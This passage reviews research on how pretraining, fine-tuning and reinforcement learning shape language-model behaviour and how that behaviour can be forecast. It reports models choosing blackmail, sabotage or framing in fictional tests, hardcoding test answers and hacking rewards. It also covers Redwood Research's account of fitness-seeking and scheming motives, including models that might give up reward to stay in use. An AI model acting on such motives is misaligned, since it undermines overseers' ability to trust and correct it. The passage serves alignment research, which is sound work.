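Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that much of the improvement from training can come from the starting model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on a standard set of 500 competition problems rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers also improved accuracy. But random rewards and rewards for wrong answers often did nothing for models from the Llama and OLMo families.

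Training on random rewards should not change a model on average, because the rewards are unrelated to what the model wrote and so raise and lower the probability of any given response equally often. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping upsets this balance. Clipping, a safeguard in GRPO, blocks further updates to a token once its probability has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20 per cent, within one batch. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11 per cent, to 1, so clipping never blocks its upward updates, but it does block downward updates below 0.72. For a token with a probability of 0.01, clipping can block updates in both directions. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen the model's most common behaviour.

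Qwen's most common method was writing out its reasoning as computer code, which rose from 65 per cent of answers to over 90 per cent. Such a shift could raise accuracy even if the model got no better at any method. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of problems with its most common method and 30 per cent with another. If it uses the first method 90 per cent of the time instead of 65 per cent, its accuracy rises from 49.5 to 57 per cent. If the most common method is the less accurate one, the same shift lowers accuracy.

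Other researchers suspect that the test problems were already in Qwen's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such results to this contamination, which would let the model recall answers instead of working them out. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this explanation by looking for the network layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. It treats a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, since a model that had learned to reason better would show the same change.

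*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that its own training problems were contaminated, because none of its data sets are among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. However, the model's training data could still include copies of those problems from elsewhere on the web. According to the paper, clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is, which would weaken Shao and colleagues' explanation.

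The model had the ability before training began, whether it was recalling answers or using its usual method more often. A rise in scores under a correct reward therefore does not show that the reward taught the skill, and another model may not show the same gain.

### What a model learned about AI beforehand

Pretraining can also affect how a model behaves when it has to choose between right and wrong. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI systems has this effect. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model received ordinary web text, and another received text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two received ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, which depicted AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

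Each model then answered questions that described a high-stakes situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. A language model had written the questions based on articles or textbooks about AI safety.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
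| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45 to 9 per cent on the article questions is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers generated about 2,800 documents for each question in which an AI made the right choice in a similar situation. They generated none for the textbook questions, so the fall from 40 to 6 per cent there is better evidence that the effect generalises. Picking one of two written options is also very different from acting in a real situation, and the error bars cover eight variations of the prompt, not repeated training runs.

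Tice and colleagues then trained all four models further in the same way, using supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. With a system prompt calling for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

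Much of the benefit therefore survived, but the starting scores did not predict all the final scores. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI started as the worst of the four, but after further training it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about aligned AI got slightly worse. The further training included no reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would survive a long reinforcement-learning run on coding tasks with flawed graders.

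Training between pretraining and reinforcement learning matters too. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then fine-tuned them for alignment. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

Fine-tuning can also pass on unintended habits. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, investigated a version of Google's Gemini that confused dates and, in a contrived test, resorted to blackmail. They traced both traits largely to the "teacher" model that wrote the fine-tuning examples. Having a different teacher write the responses to some small sets of prompts removed the traits, but deleting those prompts did not. A developer who reviews only the reinforcement-learning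 tasks would miss such a cause.

### Changing 5 per cent of the training tasks

The mix of tasks can influence behaviour just as broadly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained an OpenAI model on realistic scenarios designed to reward 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote these scenarios as conversations in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering, along with criteria for grading the responses.

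In one conversation, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. The change requires new firmware, and most of the robots are partway through a job. A good response is to look for a workaround, or to update only a few charging robots and plan how to reverse the change.

These conversations made up 5 per cent of the model's reinforcement-learning data, and OpenAI's standard tasks made up the rest. A baseline model had the same starting point and computing budget but trained only on standard tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two on 53 evaluations that other researchers had built independently, on topics including deception, reward hacking and health advice. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of them (83 per cent), and the average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons,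 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

A narrower experiment gives stronger evidence of generalisation. The researchers used only health conversations for the 5 per cent, and the model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher scores mean less cheating. Advice about medicines has little obvious connection to cheating on code, so the model had evidently learned more than how to answer health questions.

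The gains depended on how the conversations were rewarded. Training with the original rewards significantly improved seven of ten representative evaluations. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead, none of the ten improved significantly. This is consistent with the CoinRun results, where moving the coin helped because the reward moved with it.

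Some of the improvement came from the model refusing more often. It refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 per cent for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. But among responses that neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals do not explain all of the improvement. On the 16 evaluations drawn from real use, the average improvement was 3.6 points, well below the overall figure. The error bars reflect variation between test samples, not between training runs, so the effect of the random seed is unknown.

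OpenAI has not released the conversations or its standard tasks. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) therefore attempted a replication with open models and their own synthetic data. They trained for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each prompt, or 51,200 attempts in all. They reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The training improved the traits in domains it had not covered, raised scores on alignment benchmarks and made the model harder to steer with hostile prompts.

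The results were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough to improve these models, and that newer models have less room to improve. Under either explanation, the value of a task depends on the model being trained. The successful replication also used a model from the company that published the original result, so it is weak evidence that the method works across model families.

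A harmful effect has also failed to carry over to another model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a small course project, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the growth in reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues had found in o3. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in both their training tasks and their starting points, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

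### Examples of good behaviour and reasons for it

Adding good examples does not always help so broadly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4, which in fictional tests sometimes chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Each test gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The obvious remedy was to train on similar cases in which the assistant rejected the unethical option.

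| Added training data | Amount | Misaligned behaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar cases, assistant behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, assistant also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind of cases, more of them | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

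About 10,000 examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation as the tests barely helped, while examples with explicit ethical reasoning helped a great deal. The advice data differ much more from the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only talks about it. The advice data still matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth as much data.

The more important difference appeared in a separate automated audit for misbehaviour in other situations. Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misalignment there, and the model trained on advice did better than all the models trained on those cases. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases.

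It is less certain that the reasons themselves caused the improvement. To produce the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document on how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting step, the misalignment rate on the tests was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. The rewritten responses may have been better in several ways, and the experiment does not separate the effect of better reasoning from the effect of better advice.

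Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, though Kutasov and colleagues got similar results using the same prompts in reinforcement learning. They also made a small change to reinforcement-learning environments meant to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of these environments were chats without tools. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts but left the users' requests unchanged. None of the tools were useful for the requests, yet the model's behaviour in the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster, by a small but significant margin. The added text presumably made it harder for the model to treat tools as a sign that its safety training did not apply.

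Kutasov and colleagues think gaps of this kind caused most of the original problem. They suggest that when safety training gives little guidance, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it about how AI systems behave, including in science fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training used environments that rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

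### Misbehaviour that returns in familiar contexts

Harmless training data can also hide a problem without removing it. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code that nobody asked for can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Adding harmless data appears to prevent this, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that the misbehaviour often remains in contexts that resemble the harmful part of the training data.

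In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were harmless and contained no fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on mixes of insecure code and helpful chats. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. When they used a system prompt to instruct the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25 per cent for the 90 per cent mix and 22 per cent for a mix with only 20 per cent insecure code.

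A model can fit both the code examples and the harmless chats by misbehaving only when a prompt looks like code, so adding more harmless chats doesn't penalize the misbehavior. This is probably also why safety training on chats failed to correct MacDiarmid and colleagues' model on agentic tasks.

Other remedies also helped only partly. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chats. It rarely gave misaligned answers afterwards, but did so about ten times as often with the Python prompt (0.41 per cent of the time) as without it. Models trained with inoculation, an instruction that permits bad behaviour during training, misbehaved when a later prompt resembled that instruction. In one experiment, inoculated models were trained on answers matching Hitler's biography. Given the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", they gave their name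 as Hitler between 0 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the random seed.

All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may leave less of this behaviour behind, because the model trains on its own responses. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt whose exact wording they repeated in the test. In that test, 21.6 per cent of answers were misaligned when another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6 per cent when GPT-4.1 had written them. A similar experiment with Qwen3-32B showed no such benefit, so the benefit of training on a model's own answers also depends on the starting model.

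### How broadly alignment training generalises

On an optimistic reading, much of a model's behavior depends on a few general traits, and a modest amount of training can strengthen them in all settings. The improvement that carried over from health conversations to coding tasks supports this reading, as does the success of Kutasov and colleagues' advice data. If this reading is right, developers do not need to anticipate every situation a model will encounter.

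Sceptics expect training to change behaviour mainly in contexts like those used in training. In December 2026, seven months after his Anthropic colleagues published *Teaching Claude Why*, interpretability researcher Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly. The poor audit results after training on test-like cases support this view, as do the experiments with fish and Python strings.

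Part of the disagreement is about whether alignment is one property or many. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. If good conduct came from one general trait, a model that did well on one evaluation should usually do well on the others, but the average correlation between evaluations was only 0.107. A single common factor explained 28 per cent of the variation, more than the 15 to 21 per cent expected by chance. Some shared trait probably exists, but it doesn't explain most of the variation.

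The positive results are also better evidence that improvements generalise from one subject to another than that no hidden exceptions remain. A model could become more honest about health, law and most code but still cheat when a prompt resembles the flawed environments where cheating was rewarded. An average over ordinary evaluations would show the improvement but could miss the exception. A more demanding test would add cues from the training environments, such as file names or answer formats, to otherwise ordinary questions. A model with generally better traits should answer the altered questions as well as the originals.

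## Predicting learned behaviour from the training history

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers observed a policy's behaviour and then explained it. Predicting behaviour is harder, because researchers must work out from a description of the training alone how the policy will act in situations that were not in its training. They have tried this with maze agents, whose training history they can vary systematically, and more recently with language models.

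### Mazes with one goal or two

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes that contained a goal object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earned 1 point and ended the episode, and every other step subtracted 0.1. Twelve agents learned to reach one object each, over 3 million steps. Copies of these agents then trained for another 3 million steps on a second object, which gave 96 agents with two-stage histories. They later added agents whose mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned nothing, which brought the total to 298 agents.

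Each test placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no training goal had, made 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. An agent trained only to find a red cross has no reason from training to prefer a blue cross to a red ring, or the reverse. It could have wandered about, or had circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

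The agents' choices were more orderly than that. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and assumed that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often 89.73 per cent of the time, so 24 scores summarise each agent's 276 preferences fairly well.

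Shape influenced the choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and the colour black the weakest. Langosco and colleagues' agents had instead favoured colour, preferring a yellow gem to a red line. Brown and Young attribute their result to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, the standard networks for images, but the earlier agents used convolutional networks too. The choice of objects, the backgrounds and how the game draws them probably matter as well, so a forecaster cannot assume that a rule such as "shape beats colour" will hold from one maze to another.

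The two-stage agents did not simply pursue the last goal they had trained on:

- Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage, even if the second goal did not have them.
- A feature that both goals shared ended up with a higher value than it would have had from the second stage alone.
- The second goal's other feature gained much less value than it would have gained if the goals had shared nothing.

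As a result, swapping the order of two goals that shared a feature could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

### Latent policy gradients

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young simulate training on a model with ten hidden numbers instead of a network with 4.8 million parameters. They call the method latent policy gradients. Let $\phi$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks an object's features, $w$ the ten hidden numbers (the latent variables) and $S$ a table of saliences, which sets how readily training changes the value of each feature. The object's value is

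$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

and an agent alone with that object reaches it before time runs out with probability $e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$.

Simulated training then adjusts $w$ by gradient ascent to make the agent reach its goal more often. The objective includes an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$, without which the value would rise for ever. The gradient contains the factor $1-\tau v$, so the adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches $V = 1/\tau$. Every step on the way is in the same direction, $S^{T}\phi$, so one formula gives the result of a complete training stage:

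$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{V - \phi\cdot S w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^2}\; S^{T}\phi.$$

The numerator is the shortfall, the gap between the goal's current value and its target. The settings of $w$ that give the goal a value of exactly $V$ form a flat surface, and training projects $w$ onto that surface, meaning it moves $w$ to the nearest point on it. A second stage then projects $w$ from that point onto the surface for the second goal.

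Suppose colours have a salience of 1, shapes have a salience of 2, the target value is 5 and all values start at zero. The formula squares saliences, so the goal's colour receives one fifth of any shortfall and its shape receives four fifths. After training on a red cross, red is worth 1 and the cross shape is worth 4. A blue cross is therefore worth 4 and a red ring is worth 1. When offered these two objects, the agent goes to the cross about 95 per cent of the time, excluding the few episodes in which it reaches neither. If colour and shape had the same salience, both objects would be worth 2.5 and the agent would be equally likely to choose either.

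The same arithmetic reproduces the effects of a second stage. This table uses the same saliences and compares four training histories.

| Training history | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross shape | Red cross | Black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5 |
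| Black cross, then red cross | 0.2 | 1 | 4.8 | 5 | 5.8 |

An agent that starts the second stage with a preference for crosses already values a black cross at 4. The remaining shortfall is only 1, and black gets a fifth of it. Psychologists call this effect blocking in animals. A rat that has learned to expect a shock after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone. Models of this kind of learning partly inspired Brown and Young.

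In the third row, the agent values the red cross more than the black cross it trained on last, and would choose the red cross about 69 per cent of the time. The second stage did not correct this because its mazes contained no red crosses. If it had included distinguishing levels, with a red cross as a distractor alongside the black one, going to the red cross would have wasted steps, and the simulated training would have lowered the value of red.

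### How good the maze forecasts were

The full method uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Most of these numbers are in the salience table, which also allows training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another, as Brown and Young had observed in some agents. They fitted the numbers to agents with some training histories and predicted the preferences of agents with different histories. In the hardest tests, they fitted only to one-stage agents and predicted two-stage agents, or fitted only to agents without distractors and predicted agents with distractors. The method predicted better than all the alternatives they tried in every test.

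One alternative used only the last goal and did worse than the full method, so the earlier history matters. Another used both goals but not their order, and did nearly as well as the full method. Order effects therefore seem to explain only a small part of the variation between agents, although they can be large in particular cases. Brown and Young suggest that their formula may not fully capture these effects.

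The experiment is a first attempt and covers only one network architecture, one learning algorithm, one kind of task and at most two stages. It assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Each training history was run with only one random seed. Many of the histories mirror each other, for instance with the colours exchanged, which partly makes up for this. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents differing only in seed can prefer different objects, and one run per history is not enough to show how much of the remaining error is due to chance.

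A more basic limit is that the saliences come from tests of trained agents. Someone who knew how the agents were trained but had never tested one in these mazes could not have known that crosses would matter most. The method is useful for extending known results to new training histories in the same environment, but this is a smaller achievement than predicting behaviour from the environment alone.

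### Forecasts from the starting model and earlier runs

Earlier training runs also help predict what a language model will learn in a new run. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined which problems a base model learns to solve during further training and found that independent runs tended to improve the same ones. A single checkpoint from a different family of runs predicted a new run's gains better than any signal available before training, such as how often a larger model solved each problem. It was the better predictor in at least 7 of 8 held-out runs on one base model and in 9 of 10 on the other. A developer post-training a base model for the first time has no such checkpoint.

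Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a forecast that needs less history. Before reinforcement learning starts, the developers measure two things: the share $p$ of attempts that show a behaviour, and the lead in reward $g$ of those attempts over the others, in standard deviations within a group of attempts at the same task. If $L$ is the log-odds of the behaviour, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, then

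$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2k\,g\,p(1-p),$$

where $k$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A positive $g$ makes the behaviour more common, a negative $g$ makes it rarer, and a behaviour with $g$ near zero stays at its starting level.

This is a replicator equation, which population geneticists use to model the spread of a gene. It has the same form as the earlier calculation for two competing strategies, so a rare behaviour again spreads slowly.

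Reflection AI fitted $k$ on a single completed run and then reused it. A companion equation predicts that reward rises in proportion to the remaining spread of scores within groups. Across 318 runs, its forecasts for the separate parts of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, explaining about 62 per cent of the variation. Predictions based on the best score the starting model could reach in several attempts had a correlation of 0.46, explaining about 21 per cent.

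The first equation also predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection AI used such forecasts to design filters and reward changes that reduced misbehaviours such as unnecessary formatting. These were mild faults of style, visible before training began. The forecast depends on "a few dozen" groups of attempts. If that means 40 groups of 16, a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 attempts would be missing from the sample about half the time, and its reward advantage could not then be estimated.

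Developers can also change $p$ deliberately. Beam's starting policy rarely abstained on questions it could not answer, so reinforcement learning had few abstentions to reward. The developers first fine-tuned it on a set of examples in which about two thirds were abstentions. They then gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected reward only if the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Confident errors fell during training, while accuracy on questions the model could answer stayed roughly stable.

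One result in the same report shows that a model's average score before reinforcement learning can be a poor guide to how fast it will improve. The developers rewrote the reasoning in their conversational fine-tuning examples to be shorter and less formulaic. The model fine-tuned on the rewritten examples had the same conversational score as before, but it improved much faster under an identical reinforcement-learning recipe. The rewriting might have changed the spread of scores, which the equation does use.

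### Effects on behaviour that training did not target

The replicator equation tracks a behaviour on the tasks where the reward applies, but a forecaster usually also wants to know what will happen on other tasks. For example, Beam's developers trained it on tasks in which a simulated user held back information, so the model often needed to ask questions. It then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and the developers had to add penalties in those conversations.

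A forecasting contest in late 2026 tested how well people can predict such side effects in supervised fine-tuning, though not in reinforcement learning. According to megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, the organisers trained models to show more or less of each of 24 behavioural tendencies and measured how all 24 changed. Entrants had to predict a subset of the results before the organisers released them. The score was the rank correlation between predictions and results, where an uninformed guess would score 0 and the highest possible score was 0.85.

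The best entry, which was based on human psychology, scored 0.30 under the intended rule of counting blank predictions as "no effect". The best outside entry scored 0.28 under that rule and 0.36 if the scorer ignored its 672 blank cells. These scores are clearly better than chance, so side effects have some predictable structure, but a developer could not rely on such forecasts to rule out a particular side effect.

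In some set-ups, we should not expect to predict the outcome of a single run. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model choose its own reward, from 0 to 9, after each answer to questions that were mostly about itself. Sixty runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with half using one wording of the reward request and half using another. The finished models ranged from one that claimed human-like feelings to one that produced hyphenated nonsense, and they differed both within and between the two wordings.

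A plausible reason is that the reward depended on the policy. If an early batch happened to favour an odd style, the model that awarded the next rewards had already shifted towards that style, and no outside standard corrected the shift. The experiment was a small exploratory project with an unusual reward, so ordinary runs may not vary as much. It still shows that runs with the same prompts and starting model can have different outcomes.

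### Motives that cause their own reinforcement

Counting a behaviour works if the forecaster knows which behaviour to count. The behavioural selection model, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies to advanced AI, tries to predict the motives behind behaviour instead. A motive here is any pattern in the network's computation that favours actions expected to produce some result. It need not involve feelings or a long-term plan. A motive gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. The forecaster therefore draws a causal diagram, places each candidate motive on it and assesses how far pursuing that motive would lead to its own reinforcement.

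Take a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests. Redwood Research identifies three families of motives that would do about equally well in training:

- **Fitness-seeking.** The agent aims at reward itself, or at something close to it in the chain of causes, such as remaining in use.
- **Scheming.** The agent aims at something that would follow from its remaining in use, such as long-term power, and earns reward as a means to that end.
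- **A patchwork of narrower motives.** The agent wants tests to pass when there are tests, wants a reviewer's approval when there is a reviewer, and so on, and together these produce high reward.

An agent that wants to do what its developers intend would do equally well only if the tests were sound.

Training scores cannot distinguish the three families, so the forecaster has to judge which one a network is likely to form. Redwood Research calls the considerations behind this judgement implicit priors. A single aim that applies everywhere is simple and gets practice on every task, which favours fitness-seeking and scheming. Scheming also requires reasoning about why reward serves the distant aim. If training never requires that step, it might disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. Other considerations count against both. Narrow habits may be quicker to use and easier to learn, and pretraining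 gives the network human-like motives to start from.

The argument can make a motive more or less plausible, but none of these priors is quantified, so two people who accept the whole diagram can still disagree about the outcome if one expects simplicity to dominate and the other expects pretraining to. The developer can also influence the outcome. Redwood Research mentions inoculation prompting, which lets a cooperative motive earn nearly as much reward as the others.

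Trait Selection Decomposition, which Apollo Research published in December 2026 with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace some of this verbal argument with measurement. It presents a quantitative framework for describing the training pressures that make some of a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning, which gives people with rival explanations a shared way to test them. The team tested the framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models and reports that the results support it. The paper also considers training meant to prevent scheming. The practical purpose is to find the pressure behind a misaligned trait, so that developers can address the cause by removing that pressure.

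A trait can spread without causing higher scores. Suppose a model checks its work in 50 of 100 attempts. Those attempts have an average advantage of 0.2, and the other 50 have an average of −0.2. The model's reasoning mentions the grader in 8 of the attempts with checking and 2 of those without, and these mentions don't affect the score in either group. Attempts that mention the grader still have an average advantage of 0.12, against about −0.01 for the rest, so training makes mentions more common. A developer might wrongly conclude that thinking about the grader helps the model score well, when the mentions were only more common in attempts where the model checked its work.

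### Why varied tasks might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* turns part of the selection argument into equations. It sorts each attempt into one of two kinds, according to whether the model reasons about how to get reward. A fraction $p$ of attempts does so and earns $r_s$ on average, and the others earn $r_l$ through local skill, meaning know-how for that particular task. The expected reward is

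$$R = p\,r_s + (1-p)\,r_l.$$

Training raises $p$ as long as $r_s$ exceeds $r_l$. The essay calls the difference $r_s - r_l$ the skill gap. Training also improves both skills, each in proportion to how often the model uses it. The result also depends on learnability, which is how fast a skill improves, and transfer, which is how much training on one task changes behaviour on another.

On a single task, reward-seeking usually starts out rare, so almost all of the training reinforces local skill. The policy may therefore master the task through local skill before reward-seeking has time to become common. Training on more tasks favours reward-seeking if reasoning about reward transfers between them and local skills do not, because every task then reinforces the same general habit while each local skill must develop separately.

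A rough calculation shows the effect of task variety. In the equations, $1/p$ falls at a steady rate for a given skill gap while $p$ is small. Suppose that training on one task can reduce $1/p$ by 10 before local skill catches up. If the model starts out reasoning about reward in 1 attempt in 1,000, one task lowers $1/p$ from 1,000 to 990, so $p$ barely changes. With 100 tasks and complete transfer, the reductions add up to 1,000, which is enough for reward-seeking to take over. A starting rate of 1 in 10,000 would require about 1,000 tasks. If only a tenth of each reduction carried over to other tasks, that starting rate would require nearly 10,000.

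In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, the critical diversity (the number of tasks at which reward-seeking wins) rises as the starting rate falls. The boundary is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. The same pattern held when the tasks differed in difficulty and in similarity to one another.

The conclusion assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skill. The model also treats reasoning about reward as a single quantity and assumes that getting better at a task without such reasoning does not improve performance with it. That last assumption is unrealistic, and relaxing it would make reward-seeking easier to reach. One reader gives a reason it might be harder to reach: learning to reason about reward should itself take training, and if that reasoning works only by drawing on local skill, training may do better to improve the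 local skill directly.

Another objection from the comments, which seems more serious, is that variety in training favours any general skill or habit, not just reward-seeking. Arithmetic, reading instructions carefully and working out what a user wants also transfer well between tasks. Reward-seeking has a particular advantage over a general habit of doing what users want only where the grader and the user disagree. The toy model compares reward-seeking only with narrow skills, so it cannot show which general habit training would favour.

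Some experimental evidence supports the idea that tasks can pool their effects. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied whether a model learns to switch to a different action after its own attempts fail, when its prior favours carrying on. If the number of groups of attempts that included a success was below a threshold, training strengthened the habit of carrying on. Above the threshold, the model learned to switch, and did so under different rules as well. Successes under any rule counted towards the threshold, because the model learned one mechanism for all the rules. The experiments used small artificial worlds and one family of algorithms, and switching after failure is an ordinary, useful habit.

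### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known reply to the expectation that trained systems will seek reward. In this view, the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen the computations in the network that led to a rewarded action. If a robot earns reward for picking up litter, training may strengthen something like "when litter is in view, reach for it". Reward explains why the robot has that habit, but the robot need not want reward or even have a concept of it.

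This is logically correct, and *Physics of RL* accepts it, because in the extreme case a policy could memorise a good action for every training situation. The game-playing agents described earlier fit Turner's account well. The CoinRun policy ran past the coin that would have earned its reward. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent could observe its past rewards but kept following the wrong bot as its rewards fell, when an agent that aimed at reward would have stopped.

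Those agents are a poor guide to language models on this question. A network trained from scratch on mazes has no information about training, whereas a language model has already learned about reinforcement learning, graders and test suites from text before it receives its first reward. Some models reason about graders without being prompted to. If such reasoning sometimes leads to a higher score, reward can strengthen it through the process Turner describes, and reward-seeking would then be one of the habits shaped by reward.

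Much of the dispute therefore depends on what a model tries during training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that the reward function can only evaluate motives the model explores. If a model never thinks about its grader, training can't reinforce such thinking, even if it would have earned a high reward. When forecasting what a model will learn, how often it has a motive at the start of training is thus at least as important as how much that motive would be rewarded.

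Current behaviour does not fit either picture neatly. Models hardcode answers to tests, train on test data and play down problems in their work. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that such misbehaviour increasingly resembles a motive to perform well in training and evaluation, but also calls it "still somewhat incoherent". This behaviour could come from either a patchwork of habits, some of them about graders, or a general motive that has not fully formed.

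### Predictions that would separate the accounts

All these motives lead to high reward in training, so a test can only distinguish them in a situation where they lead to different actions. The table lists the behaviour expected from idealised cases, assuming the model believes what the developers tell it.

| What drives the model | It learns that the grader now prefers the opposite style | Developers offer it control of its own reward in an isolated test |
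|---|---|---|
| Habits that reward has shaped | Keeps its style until further training changes it | Mostly carries on with the task |
| Reward on the current episode | Switches at once | Takes the maximum reward |
| Continued influence in deployment | Switches if that helps it stay in use | Declines, if accepting would lead developers to replace it |
| The developers' intentions | Keeps the style that the developers want | Declines, unless they really want it to accept |

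The first test resembles the method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3. They found that the model's choices followed its beliefs about the grader more closely late in training. Fixed habits of style can't easily explain this result. A motive to seek reward could explain it, but so could a narrower habit of checking what the grader prefers when writing code. Repeating the test on kinds of task that were not in training would help to separate these two explanations, because a narrow habit should weaken on those tasks.

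Redwood Research calls the second test an honest test because the developers tell the truth about the offer. It should expose a model that pursues only reward on the current episode, since the developers' later actions don't affect that reward. But in the last column of the table, a model that seeks lasting influence behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions. A reward-seeking model may also decline if it suspects a trick. If developers then train against the models that accept, they may teach the next model to distrust the offer, or select for one that gives up reward now to stay in use.

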